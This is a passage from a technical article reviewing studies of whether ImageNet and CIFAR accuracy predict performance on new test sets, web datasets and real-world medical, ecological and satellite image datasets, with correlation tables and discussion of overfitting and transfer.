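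The agreement holds without the weak methods, unlike in the invented example with method E. Excluding the five classifiers below 90% accuracy, Pearson's r is still 0.97 and the slope is 1.8.

Cutout, a training method that blanks out a square in each training image, also improved accuracy on both test sets. It added only 0.12 points to a Shake-Shake network on the original test set but about 1.5 points on the new one. For a Wide ResNet, it added about 1 point on the original and 2.2 on the new. These gains are imprecise because there are so few images, but they show no sign that Cutout helped only on the images that researchers had been reusing.

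### Where the lost accuracy went

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the population of images it came from, let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its population, and let L be the share of images that a classifier gets wrong. Then

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

The adaptivity gap, L(D) − L(S), is the extra error on fresh images from the original population, compared with the test images that researchers tuned against. A large gap means test-set overfitting. The distribution gap, L(D′) − L(D), is positive if the new images are harder in general. The generalization gap, L(S′) − L(D′), depends on which images were drawn for the new test set. That chance variation moves a typical accuracy by about 1.2 points either way, which is too little to explain the eight points lost by ordinary networks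 such as ResNet-110.

The adaptivity and distribution gaps are harder to separate, because nobody can measure the error on a whole population. Recht and colleagues tried several more specific explanations and found none that accounted for much:

- By their count, 8% of the original test images have a near-copy in the training set. Leaving these out would lower a network with 93% accuracy to 92.4%.
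- Searching for new hyperparameters raised the accuracy of a VGG network on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8% at best.
- Adding half of the new images to the training set raised it from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another.
- Networks trained to tell the old test images from the new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, when guessing gives 50%.

Nine graduate students also labelled the images that the classifiers had most often got wrong. On average they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the old ones, so the new ones don't seem to be harder for people.

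With ImageNet, the researchers could deliberately vary the difficulty. They collected new photographs from Flickr and asked at least ten crowd workers per image whether it showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who said yes. The researchers then made three test sets of 10,000 images each from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original ImageNet images in the set that best matched their selection frequencies. It was 3.2 points lower in a set limited to images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher in a set of the images that workers had selected most often.

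Accuracy differs by 14 points across the three new test sets, although all have correct labels and come from the same source. That is about as large as the spread among nearly all the convolutional networks tested. Accuracy on each set still follows accuracy on the original closely. For the matched set, the slope is 1.11, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.19. PNASNet fell from first to third on that set and NASNet rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2%. A small change in how people select images can therefore make a published accuracy misleading without changing the ranking much.

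### What a slope above 1 rules out

Recht and colleagues found slopes of 1.69 and 1.11, which suggests that test-set overfitting was not behind the progress on CIFAR-10. Overfitting should have hurt the newest networks most, since they came out of the longest series of trials on the same images. Their lead would then have shrunk on new images, pushing the slope below 1 or, in an extreme case, flattening the line at the top.

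Some of the steepness comes from measuring in points of accuracy. The error rate of the best CIFAR-10 network nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the worst classifier roughly doubled, from 16.7% to 32.1%. The better networks lost fewer points, but their error rates grew by a larger factor, so whether they coped better with the new images depends on the measure.

A different scale makes this easier to judge. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues got a better fit on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p by Φ⁻¹(p), the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. They offer a simple model that would produce a straight line on this scale. Each image has a difficulty d, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each network has a skill s and classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − d). Averaged over all images,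 this gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A new test set changes μ and σ but not s, so accuracies rise or fall while the order stays the same. The model is meant as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it fits the CIFAR-10 figures well. On the probit scale, the best network lost about 0.45, ResNet-110 about 0.47 and the worst classifier about 0.50, roughly as expected if the new images were harder by a fixed amount for every classifier. The later networks look neither much more robust nor more overfitted on this scale.

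This check would miss overfitting that had inflated every network's score equally. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that ruling it out would probably require a test set drawn at random from the same pool as the original. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, has many such test sets. It splits each competition's test data into a public part, on which competitors see their scores during the competition, and a private part used to decide the winner. When the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so a systematic difference between public and private scores is evidence of overfitting.

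Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, and in 33 of these the private scores followed the public ones almost one for one. The organisers of the other competition confirmed problems with its split. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the largest gap in the four biggest competitions was only about one point. Statistical tests showed more small gaps than chance would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but too little to matter for most purposes.

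Five of the 34 competitions had clearly larger average gaps. One was the competition with the faulty split. The others had very little test data, such as 90 public examples or recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's test set, as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse. They chose not to study changes in rank because noise alone will reorder teams with nearly equal scores.

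None of these results test for dataset-level overfitting, since a method that was good only at CIFAR-style photographs would have kept its advantage on the new ones and could easily have shown a slope above 1. The two parts of a Kaggle test set likewise share the dataset's quirks.

### Twelve other web datasets

Testing for dataset-level overfitting requires training the same networks on other data. Kornblith and colleagues did this with 16 architectures from the Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet families, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. Their 12 datasets include CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and collections of food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and scenes. The training sets range from 2,040 to 75,750 images. When fine-tuning or training from scratch, they tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each network and dataset.

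Their correlations compare ImageNet accuracy with average accuracy on the 12 datasets, both in log odds:

| How the networks learned the new dataset | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, all networks pretrained with the same settings | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Frozen features, published networks | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Training from scratch | 0.55 | 0.59 |

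The correlation after fine-tuning was 0.96 across 16 networks, with a Fisher confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.99, so it is strong even allowing for the small number of networks. Training choices that greatly harmed frozen features, such as label smoothing, mattered much less after fine-tuning, presumably because fine-tuning can change the features. But the correlation on a single target dataset is probably weaker than 0.96, because averaging over 12 datasets cancels out much of what is peculiar to each.

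For networks trained from scratch, dataset size seems to have made a large difference. The correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, which include CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 0.29 on the seven smaller ones. The Fisher interval for the larger datasets, 0.63 to 0.95, barely overlaps the one for the small datasets. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a better guide to how an architecture will do on CIFAR-sized web datasets than on small ones, and small datasets are common in medicine.

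On the car and aircraft datasets, pretraining made little difference to the best network, Inception v4. Its accuracy was 92.7% from scratch and 93.3% with fine-tuning on cars, and 88.8% and 89.0% on aircraft. Architectures that did better on ImageNet still tended to be more accurate on these two datasets. This suggests that the architectures themselves helped, not just what the networks had learned from ImageNet's images.

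Kornblith and colleagues concluded that, broadly, computer vision had not overfitted to ImageNet as a dataset. Their evidence supports this only for web photographs, since all 12 datasets came from the web. Some of the classes also appear in ImageNet, including most of the breeds in the pet dataset. ImageNet also has 59 classes of birds and about 45 of fruit, vegetables and prepared dishes. A network that already distinguishes dog breeds well has an advantage on a dataset of dog breeds, so a high correlation there is not very surprising.

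### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried to remove this kind of overlap. They built a dataset about as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it, and asked whether using it would have led researchers to the same architectures.

They started from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion web images with captions. They listed the WordNet nouns that occur in the captions and removed any that belong to an ImageNet class. For each remaining noun, they looked for images whose captions resembled its dictionary definition. They measured the resemblance with RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text and so not on ImageNet images. They kept the 1,000 nouns with the best matches and took 1,000 images for each. The classes, which include "cleats" and "batter", are largely unrelated. Nobody checked the labels, so many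 are wrong.

ImageNet and ImageNot do look different. A network trained to tell their images apart was right 97% of the time. It had far more training data than the networks that could hardly distinguish the old CIFAR-10 test images from the new ones, but it did much better than chance even when trained on 1,000 examples.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet: EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer, ResNet-152, Inception V3, DenseNet-161, MobileNet V3, VGG-19 and AlexNet.

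Dividing each network's accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset gives ratios with a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet and ImageNot, and a slope of 1.01. The slope would be lower if accuracy gains were compared in percentage points. From AlexNet to EfficientNet, accuracy rose 28 points on ImageNet, from 57% to 85%, and about 20 points on ImageNot, from about 40% to about 60%. Both are relative increases of about half.

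Researchers who know which ranking to expect may keep tuning until they get it. To guard against this, Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the number of tuning runs per architecture in advance. They widened the search only if a network failed to train at all, and then they widened it for every architecture.

The same nine architectures, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, also ranked in the ImageNet order, within noise. Many of the best networks had overlapping error bars over three runs. This suggests that the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings match when the differences between architectures are large, but it remains unclear whether they match when the differences are small.

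ImageNot is good evidence that the ranking of models on ImageNet did not depend on ImageNet's particular classes or careful labels. There are several reasons not to generalize much beyond that.

The comparison covers only nine architectures, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022, and most of the steps between them are large. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers, only networks less than a point apart changed order, and a set of milestone architectures contains few pairs that close. Such a wide range of quality makes it easier for the rankings to agree. Choosing between two recent networks is harder than telling ResNet from AlexNet.

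Salaudeen and Hardt also picked architectures that had been influential, judging influence partly by whether common software libraries offered them. Architectures usually become popular because they work for many people on many kinds of data. One that did well on ImageNet and badly elsewhere would probably have dropped out of use and not been among the nine. The rankings are therefore more likely to agree for these architectures than for a random sample of new designs.

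The comparison doesn't isolate architecture, either. Each network started from the training settings that had worked for it on ImageNet. The settings for the three highest-ranked architectures allow 300 or 600 passes through the data and include heavy augmentation, while those for ResNet-152, VGG-19 and AlexNet allow 90 passes and list no such augmentation. The identical ranking may therefore reflect better training methods as well as better architectures. This doesn't matter to someone who will adopt both, but someone who adopts only the architecture has less reason to expect the same gain.

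Finally, ImageNot has about a million images, all from the web, so it is far larger and more diverse than a clinic's collection of 3,000 eye photographs. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that scale and diversity may be what matters about ImageNet, and they note that rankings didn't carry over cleanly to the small datasets of Kornblith and colleagues.

### Where the agreement weakens

Rankings can change a good deal even when the classes stay the same, if the pictures look different enough. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods of self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from images without labels. All 12 networks used the ResNet-50 architecture, so the comparison is between training methods. The researchers added a simple classifier trained on ImageNet labels to each network, then tested the networks on the usual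 ImageNet validation images and on five variants. The counts of pairs below come from their published ranks.

| Test images | Pearson's r with ImageNet | Pairs ordered differently, out of 66 | Rank of DINO, first on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL: the same photographs with corrected labels | 0.99 | 3 | 1 |
| v2: the new photographs of Recht and colleagues | 0.99 | 7 | 1 |
| Rendition: images in other styles | about 0.6 | 18 | 7 |
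| Sketch: drawings without colour or texture | about 0.6 | 17 | 8 |
| Adversarial: photographs that most networks get wrong | about 0.6 | 13 | 3 |

On the close copies of ImageNet, the ranking held about as well as it had for ordinary supervised networks. On sketches and renditions, about a quarter of the pairs of methods switched order. DINO and SwAV, the two best methods on ImageNet, fell to seventh and eighth on renditions and swapped those two places on sketches. MoCo scored 0.7 points below DINO on ImageNet, but 5.5 points above it on renditions and 6.9 points above it on sketches.

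The value of 0.6 is uncertain. With 12 methods, the Fisher interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87. The result for the adversarial photographs is especially weak evidence, because every network scored near the bottom of the scale, between 1.1% and 3.3%.

Ozbulak and colleagues tested the networks on drawings without first training them on drawings. A hospital or mapping agency would normally train the networks on its own images first, as Kornblith and colleagues did with cars and flowers, and the networks might then rank as they did on the benchmark. After such training on the real-world datasets of Fang and colleagues, the ranking matched the benchmark's only partly.

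## Nineteen ImageNet models fine-tuned on six real-world datasets

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet on six real-world datasets. Among networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on each dataset ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. In Kornblith's earlier experiment on 12 web datasets, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy after fine-tuning.

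### Choosing the datasets

Each dataset had to have images from somewhere other than the web, a task set by domain experts with an application in mind, and well-tuned results from other people for comparison. Those results help explain why accuracy on a dataset might not rise with ImageNet accuracy. Better ImageNet networks may not help on the task, or the task may be so easy that mediocre networks already do about as well as possible. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a mediocre network already gets 99% right, so the dataset is a poor test of whether better ImageNet networks are useful.

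Four of the datasets come from the most popular image classification competitions on Kaggle. The researchers added camera-trap photographs and EuroSAT for variety.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training images | Evaluation images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps-20 | name the animal | 15 | 14,071 | 15,215 | accuracy |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | grade diabetic retinopathy | 5 | 2,930 | 732 | quadratic weighted kappa |
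| Human Protein Atlas | find where in a cell a protein sits | 28 | 22,582 | 5,664 | macro F1 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | detect skin cancer | 2 | 46,372 | 11,592 | area under the ROC curve |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | tell healthy leaves from four diseases | 5 | 17,118 | 4,279 | accuracy |
| EuroSAT | classify land use and land cover | 10 | 21,600 | 5,400 | accuracy |

A camera trap takes a series of pictures when something moves, and all of them get the same label, so some pictures labeled with an animal don't visibly show one. The evaluation pictures come from the same places as the training pictures, so the scores may not hold for a camera somewhere new.

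A protein image can have several labels at once. For each label, the F1 score combines precision P (the share of the network's positive answers that are right) with recall R (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 28 labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. *Analysis of the Human Protein Atlas Image Classification competition* (Ouyang, Winsnes and colleagues, 2019) reports 12,885 training images for the most common label and 11 for the rarest. A few images can therefore change the score noticeably.

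### Networks and tuning

The 19 networks range in ImageNet accuracy from 56.5% (AlexNet, 2012) to 83.4% (EfficientNet B4, 2019). The newest is ConvNeXt-tiny, from 2022. Sixteen are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The other three are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

Fang and colleagues tuned every network separately on every dataset. They searched a grid of 60 combinations of optimizer, learning-rate schedule, learning rate and weight decay, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain their results. They did, however, give two of the transformers slightly smaller images than the other networks, 224 pixels across instead of 256.

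Each published score is the network's best result over the grid. For most of the datasets, the same held-out images seem to have been used both to choose the settings and to measure the result. This inflates every network's score a little and adds noise on a set as small as the 732 eye photographs.

The preprint appeared in January 2023 and the conference version later that year, so the study predates several widely used pretrained models that Stevens tested on ecology images, such as DINOv2 (trained on unlabelled images), SigLIP (trained on images with text) and BioCLIP (specialised in biology).

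### The trend above 70%

Fourteen of the 19 networks have more than 70% ImageNet accuracy, and Fang and colleagues report the correlations and slopes for these 14. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlations for all 19 networks were calculated from the scores they list, and the 95% intervals were calculated with the Fisher transformation.

| Dataset | r, all 19 networks | r, 14 networks above 70% | 95% interval for the 14 | Slope for the 14 |
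|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.79 | 0.17 | −0.40 to 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Eye photographs | 0.66 | 0.06 | −0.49 to 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Proteins | 0.82 | 0.26 | −0.31 to 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.87 | 0.44 | −0.12 to 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | 0.79 | 0.12 | −0.44 to 0.61 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.49 to 0.57 | 0.00 |

Models with ImageNet accuracy ten points higher tended to score about three points higher on proteins, one point higher on camera traps, and half a point higher or less on the other four datasets. VGG-16, a 2014 design with 73.4% ImageNet accuracy, ranked second of the 19 on camera traps, tied for second on eye photographs, and ranked third on cassava. EfficientNet B4, the most accurate of the 19 on ImageNet, ranked ninth on camera traps, twelfth on eye photographs, fourth on cassava, and sixteenth on EuroSAT.

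All six intervals include zero and extend above 0.55, so the data fit anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. The correlations also depend heavily on single networks. Without ConvNeXt-tiny, the camera-trap correlation drops from 0.17 to −0.05.

The main coefficients are the same in both versions of the paper and match values recomputed from the listed scores to within 0.02. But the conference version has an appendix, missing from the preprint by Fang and colleagues, that covers six more networks. Two of these, Swin Base (83.6% on ImageNet) and CAFormer B36 (85.5%), are strong. Adding them to the other 14 raises every correlation.

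| Dataset | r, 16 networks | Slope, 16 networks | Best score of the original 19 | Better score of the two new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.43 | 0.28 | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Eye photographs | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Proteins | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.702 | 0.737 |
| Melanoma | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.963 | 0.967 |
| Cassava | 0.31 | 0.06 | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| EuroSAT | 0.36 | 0.02 | 99.3% | 99.4% |

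The slopes went up slightly, according to the appendix, but that understates the change on camera traps, where the slope rose from 0.11 to 0.28. On five of the six datasets, one of the two new networks beat all of the original 19, though some margins are tiny. The melanoma correlation is now distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.86. With these two networks included, the paper's main claim, that architecture improvements after VGG brought little or no progress on four of the six datasets, looks weaker. The slopes for eye photographs, cassava and EuroSAT are still close to zero.

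### Could chance or a narrow range explain it?

If the relation were linear across all 19 networks, the range-restriction formula would predict correlations between 0.38 and 0.65 for the 14 networks above 70%. All six observed correlations are lower than predicted, but each prediction falls within the interval for the observed value. On this evidence alone, range restriction could explain a good part of the drop.

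But the narrow range of ImageNet accuracies can't explain the contrast with the web datasets. The networks in that earlier experiment covered an even narrower range, from 71.6% to 80.8%, and the correlation was still 0.96. That correlation used average accuracy over 12 datasets, so it should be compared with one that uses an average over the six real-world datasets. Standardizing the 14 networks' scores on each dataset and averaging them gives a correlation of about 0.28 with ImageNet accuracy. The interval is −0.30 to 0.70, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for the web datasets. ImageNet accuracy may well help predict performance on real-world images, but it was clearly a worse predictor there than on web images.

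### Was there room to improve?

On EuroSAT there was hardly any. Ten of the 19 networks scored above 99%, so its flat slope is weak evidence.

On the eye photographs, by contrast, networks of this kind could evidently do better, but choosing one with higher ImageNet accuracy didn't raise the score. The winning entry on Kaggle's hidden test images, an ensemble of several networks, reached a kappa of 0.936. One of its members, an Inception-ResNet v2, reached 0.927 alone. When Fang and colleagues submitted the same architecture with larger images, more augmentation and extra data from an earlier competition, they got 0.896. Their ResNet-50 also got 0.896, and their deeper ResNet-152 got 0.890.

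Changing the training method by adding rotations and colour changes to the training images raised the best ResNet-50 score from 0.867 to 0.900. That gain is about twice the 0.017 gap between the best and worst of the 14 architectures on the researchers' own evaluation images. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test images.

The protein task also had room for improvement. Ouyang and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.593 for the competition's winner, while human experts had reached 0.71 on a similar dataset. Adding about 78,000 public images raised the winning team's score from 0.510 to 0.552, and a search for better augmentation raised the third-placed team's from 0.477 to 0.499. Fang and colleagues' networks reached 0.70, but on different images, so they didn't necessarily match the experts.

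The same problem arises with melanoma. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* lists a best score of 0.963, while the competition's winners reached 0.949 on the hidden test images. Those hidden images were probably harder, because *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (2020), the winners' own account, gives 0.960 for the same ensemble in cross-validation on the training data. One of the CLIP networks described below reached 0.974 on the same evaluation images as the 0.963 score, and that comparison is a cleaner test of saturation.

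The evidence for cassava is thinner. The competition's winner got 89.5% with EfficientNet B4, 89.4% with a MobileNet and 91.3% with an ensemble. An ensemble could therefore improve on a single network, but perhaps not by much.

### Classes, dataset size, parameters and metric

The real-world datasets have between 2 and 28 classes, fewer than most of the 12 web datasets, but having few classes does not seem to be enough to remove the correlation with ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned 16 of their networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using the same tuning grid, and found a strong correlation. This control also makes it unlikely that their fine-tuning procedure explains the results on the real-world datasets.

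The researchers plotted the CIFAR-10 scores only against ImageNet accuracy. They did not report how well CIFAR-10 accuracy predicts the six real-world scores, although their experiments produced both. That comparison would have directly tested this relationship for fine-tuned networks.

The 12 web datasets are a better control for dataset size than CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, more than any of the six real-world datasets. The web datasets ranged from 2,040 to 75,750 training images, so some were as small as the set of eye photographs. *CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 ImageNet architectures on a much larger medical dataset, CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays. Spearman's ρ between ImageNet accuracy and the X-ray score was 0.06 with pretraining and 0.08 without.

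The pretrained X-ray networks are hard to rank reliably because their scores are so close. All 16 had an average area under the ROC curve between 0.853 and 0.866, and each score has a 95% interval of about ±0.013. Ke and colleagues suggest that architectures found by automated search, such as EfficientNet, may have overfitted to ImageNet, which would be dataset-level overfitting. But among their pretrained networks, one EfficientNet came first and another came last.

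Fang and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters was not a good predictor either. The two VGG networks, among the largest with more than 130 million parameters each, did better on several datasets than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. But DenseNet-121, with 8 million, was the best of the 19 on proteins, and ConvNeXt-tiny, with 29 million, was the best on camera traps, eye photographs and melanoma. Size predicted performance better on chest X-rays, with a ρ of 0.56 for pretrained networks and 0.79 for those that weren't pretrained, though larger versions of the same design performed only slightly better.

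The choice of metric affected the trend for melanoma, but it doesn't explain the trend for the eye photographs, where accuracy and kappa gave much the same result.

### What the other real-world datasets add

If ImageNet accuracy predicts real-world performance poorly, scores on other real-world datasets might predict it better. Fang and colleagues tested this on all six datasets with the two F-tests described for the eye photographs. The F-tests and Spearman correlations below cover all 19 networks.

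| Dataset | F, adding the average of the other five | F, adding ImageNet accuracy | ρ with the average | ρ with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 8.2 (p = 0.01) | 0.69 (p = 0.42) | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Eye photographs | 31.0 (p = 0.00004) | 4.6 (p = 0.047) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Proteins | 11.8 (p = 0.003) | 0.84 (p = 0.37) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Melanoma | 5.8 (p = 0.03) | 7.8 (p = 0.01) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
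| Cassava | 13.2 (p = 0.002) | 0.14 (p = 0.71) | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| EuroSAT | 2.9 (p = 0.11) | 0.72 (p = 0.41) | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The average added significant information to ImageNet accuracy on every dataset except EuroSAT. ImageNet accuracy added significant information to the average only for eye photographs and melanoma. The average's advantage in rank correlation was large for camera traps, eye photographs and cassava, and negligible for proteins and melanoma.

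Weak networks such as AlexNet could account for some of this, because they do badly on almost every dataset. In the listed scores for the 14 networks above 70%, camera-trap accuracy has a correlation of 0.87 with the eye score and 0.78 with cassava accuracy, while ImageNet accuracy has correlations of 0.06 and 0.12. The eye and cassava scores therefore can't be mostly noise. The networks differ in ways that carry over between these tasks but are hardly reflected in ImageNet accuracy.

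Model rankings differ among the real-world datasets. Among the same 14 networks, the correlation between proteins and EuroSAT is −0.45. The three vision transformers take the bottom three places on proteins and on cassava, but two of them are in the top three on EuroSAT. Fang and colleagues suggest using average accuracy over their six datasets as a benchmark, but someone with a new kind of image would still need to know which of the six it resembles.

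The average may also partly measure how well a network responds to the fine-tuning procedure, because the same team used the same procedure for every network on all six datasets. Showing that the useful information is specific to real-world images would require putting an average over web datasets, from networks fine-tuned in the same way, into the same F-test.

### Augmentation and broader pretraining

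Fang and colleagues also varied the training method while keeping the architecture fixed. They fine-tuned three versions of ResNet-50, one pretrained with standard augmentation, one with AugMix and one with RandAugment. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen alterations. The scores below are for fine-tuning with the default augmentation.

| Pretraining | ImageNet | Camera traps | Eye photographs |
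|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 72.0% | 0.921 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 71.6% | 0.924 |
| RandAugment | 78.8% | 72.9% | 0.919 |

Pretraining with RandAugment improved camera-trap accuracy under all three kinds of fine-tuning augmentation. Pretraining with AugMix lowered camera-trap accuracy under all three, although it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points. Using RandAugment during fine-tuning also usually helped the ResNets. For example, it raised the standard network's camera-trap accuracy from 72.0% to 73.6%. It did little for the two transformers in the experiment.

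The eye scores in this experiment should be interpreted cautiously. Training used 50 passes through the data instead of the 30 in the main experiment, and the transformer DeiT-small scored 0.929 with default augmentation, up from 0.921. The higher score would have moved it from thirteenth place to second. It also would have lowered the correlation between scores on eye photographs and camera traps among the 14 networks from 0.87 to 0.73, which is still high.

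A further experiment tested CLIP, a family of OpenAI networks pretrained on images paired with text, from a much broader collection than ImageNet. The largest CLIP network, which takes 336-pixel images, beat all of the original 19 on all six datasets. It led by 4.7 points on camera traps (83.2% against 78.5%) but by only 0.2 or 0.3 points on cassava and EuroSAT.

That network is also large and uses larger images than most, so a comparison within one architecture is more informative. When the transformer ViT-B/16 was pretrained with CLIP instead of on ImageNet, its score rose from 72.1% to 77.8% on camera traps and from 0.585 to 0.637 on proteins, but fell from 0.926 to 0.921 on eye photographs. ResNet-50 also gained on proteins and lost on eye photographs, and its melanoma score fell from 0.952 to 0.935.

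The six CLIP networks rank in exactly the same order on melanoma as on ImageNet, but on proteins there is almost no relation (ρ = 0.09). Six networks is a small sample, and the ones with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to be bigger, but the melanoma result is consistent with the higher correlation the researchers found when they added Swin and CAFormer.

### Why web images might be different

Fang and colleagues conjecture that the important difference is whether the target images come from the web. A large enough network trained on a large enough share of the web will have been trained on images much like those in any web-scraped dataset, but not necessarily on anything like a retinal scan or a stained cell. Methods that make better use of web images could therefore keep improving results on web-scraped benchmarks without improving results in a clinic.

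Their distance measurements only partly support this, because visual distance alone doesn't explain where ImageNet accuracy stops being useful. The Fréchet inception distance from ImageNet ranges from 152 to 231 for the real-world datasets and from 40 to 183 for the web datasets. These ranges overlap, and the web photographs of aircraft are further from ImageNet than the camera traps, cassava leaves and satellite tiles. Proteins are the furthest from ImageNet, yet they have the steepest slope of the six real-world datasets.

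The CLIP results also give the conjecture mixed support. Broader pretraining helped with microscope images of proteins, which should be rare on the web, but not consistently with melanoma or eye photographs. With only six datasets, it is hard to tell whether the images' origin outside the web matters or other differences do, such as labels that need an expert or classes that differ in fine texture. Pretraining also affects every score, and removing its influence requires training from scratch.

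## Five hundred network designs trained from scratch on nine datasets

In *Is it Enough to Optimize CNN Architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) trained 500 convolutional networks from scratch on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and six other datasets to compare network designs without the influence of pretraining. Their appendix reports correlations between performance on CIFAR and on real-world datasets, and these are stronger for CIFAR-100 than for ImageNet.

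### Drawing the designs

All 500 networks come from AnyNetX, a family of designs with the same kind of first layer and final classifier but different layers in between. Those layers form four stages, each a stack of identical blocks. A stage has four settings: the number of blocks (up to 16), their width in channels (up to 1,024), how much each block narrows its channels in the middle, and how many channels its convolutions process together. The researchers drew all 16 settings at random and kept only networks that need 360 to 400 million operations per image, about one-thirtieth as many as ResNet-152.

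They chose this narrow range of computation so that no network would perform better just because it was bigger. Using small networks also kept the study's computing time manageable. Its 7,500 training runs took 85 days of computing on one GPU, or about 16 minutes per run.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Pixels across | Spearman's ρ with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects (museum beetles) | 63,000 | 291 | 296 | 0.967 |
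| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 10,000 | 7 | 296 | 0.517 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 43,000 | 9 | 312 | 0.476 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 100 | 32 | 0.476 |
| Concrete (cracks in buildings) | 40,000 | 2 | 227 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | 32 | −0.104 |
| Natural (scenes such as forests and streets) | 25,000 | 6 | 150 | −0.380 |
| Powerline (outdoor images with or without power lines) | 8,000 | 2 | 128 | −0.436 |

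With 500 designs, chance shifts a correlation coefficient near zero by only about 0.09 in either direction, so these figures are much more precise than those from studies of a dozen networks. However, the result for the concrete dataset means little because the dataset is saturated, with almost every design's error below 0.5%. Tuggener and colleagues declined to draw conclusions from it in the 2022 journal version.

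Visual similarity to ImageNet doesn't explain the order of the table. Pinned beetles and magnified skin lesions look nothing like most ImageNet photographs, yet they have higher correlations with ImageNet than everyday scenes do. These results also don't support Fang's conjecture that the web origin of the images matters most. However, the conjecture was about networks pretrained on web images, so it could still be right for those.

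### CIFAR against the real-world datasets

The appendix gives Spearman's ρ for every pair of datasets except those involving concrete. Four of the remaining datasets are clearly real-world ones.

| Target dataset | ρ with ImageNet | ρ with CIFAR-10 | ρ with CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs | 0.476 | 0.594 | 0.695 |
| Skin lesions | 0.517 | 0.429 | 0.669 |
| Power lines | −0.436 | 0.660 | 0.379 |
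| Insects | 0.967 | −0.105 | 0.430 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Of the three benchmarks, CIFAR-100 has the highest average correlation with the other datasets and is never a very poor predictor. Tuggener and colleagues note that CIFAR-100, HAM10000 and the reef images correlate with one another at about 0.69, and that all three have moderate to high correlations with most of the other datasets. CIFAR-10 predicts about as well as ImageNet on average, but it does well on different datasets. It is the best of the three benchmarks for power lines but useless for insects.

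If the scores were normally distributed, ranking the designs by CIFAR-100 score would put about 25% of pairs of designs in the wrong order for reefs, 26% for skin lesions, 35% for insects and 37% for power lines. Ranking them by CIFAR-10 score would put 26% of pairs in the wrong order for power lines, 29% for reefs, 35% for skin lesions and slightly more than half for insects.

A check on class balance gives an idea of how high these correlations could be. Most HAM10000 images show ordinary moles, so the researchers cut that class to the size of the second-largest and retrained all 500 designs. Errors on the full and reduced versions correlated at only 0.66 (probably Pearson's r; the plot doesn't name the coefficient). For the reef images, the same check gave 0.86. CIFAR-100 predicted the HAM10000 ranking about as well as the reduced version of HAM10000 did. HAM10000 is fairly small, and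 the resulting noise may be limiting both correlations.

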